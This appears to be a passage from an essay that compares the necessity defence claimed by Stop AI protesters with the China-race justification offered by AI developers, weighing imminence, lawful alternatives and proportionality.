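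Developers would almost certainly answer that a freeze would let China win. This would be relevant, because a judge considering a temporary order has to compare the harm of granting it with the harm of refusing it. The companies would then have to support their claim with evidence that the other side could challenge, which would test the argument better than more speeches would, whatever the judge decided.

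### Protesters and developers plead the same defence

Reichstadter's claim in front of OpenAI's door has the same form as the claims developers make about China. Both he and the developers describe an approaching catastrophe, say ordinary methods are too slow, and conclude that they may do something that would otherwise be wrong. A fair judge would have to hold both claims to the same conditions.

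Developers would have similar trouble denying that the threat is imminent. If a Chinese system that might arrive in 2028 is close enough to justify racing, extinction within one to three years is close enough to justify a protest. But if Stop AI's members rely on forecasts of very fast progress, they have to let developers rely on them too.

The objection in *Schoon* that a protest works only if somebody else decides to act also applies to some developers. Anthropic says its presence at the frontier makes AI safer because competitors copy its safety practices. This benefit depends on other people's decisions, just as Stop AI's plan does, though Anthropic has more evidence than Stop AI that others respond. But Anthropic's presence also gives competitors a reason to go faster.

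The protesters meet the remaining conditions better than developers do. They did not help to start the race, and they do not stand to make billions of dollars if a court accepts their plea. The harm they did was tiny compared with a risk of extinction, so they need much less evidence to show that it was the lesser evil. They had lawful alternatives, but a developer has more, since it can delay its own launches and talk to ministers and presidents. If locking a door on a Saturday is not excused because it was unnecessary, a company that skips its safety tests needs a much better argument than Kaufmyn's.
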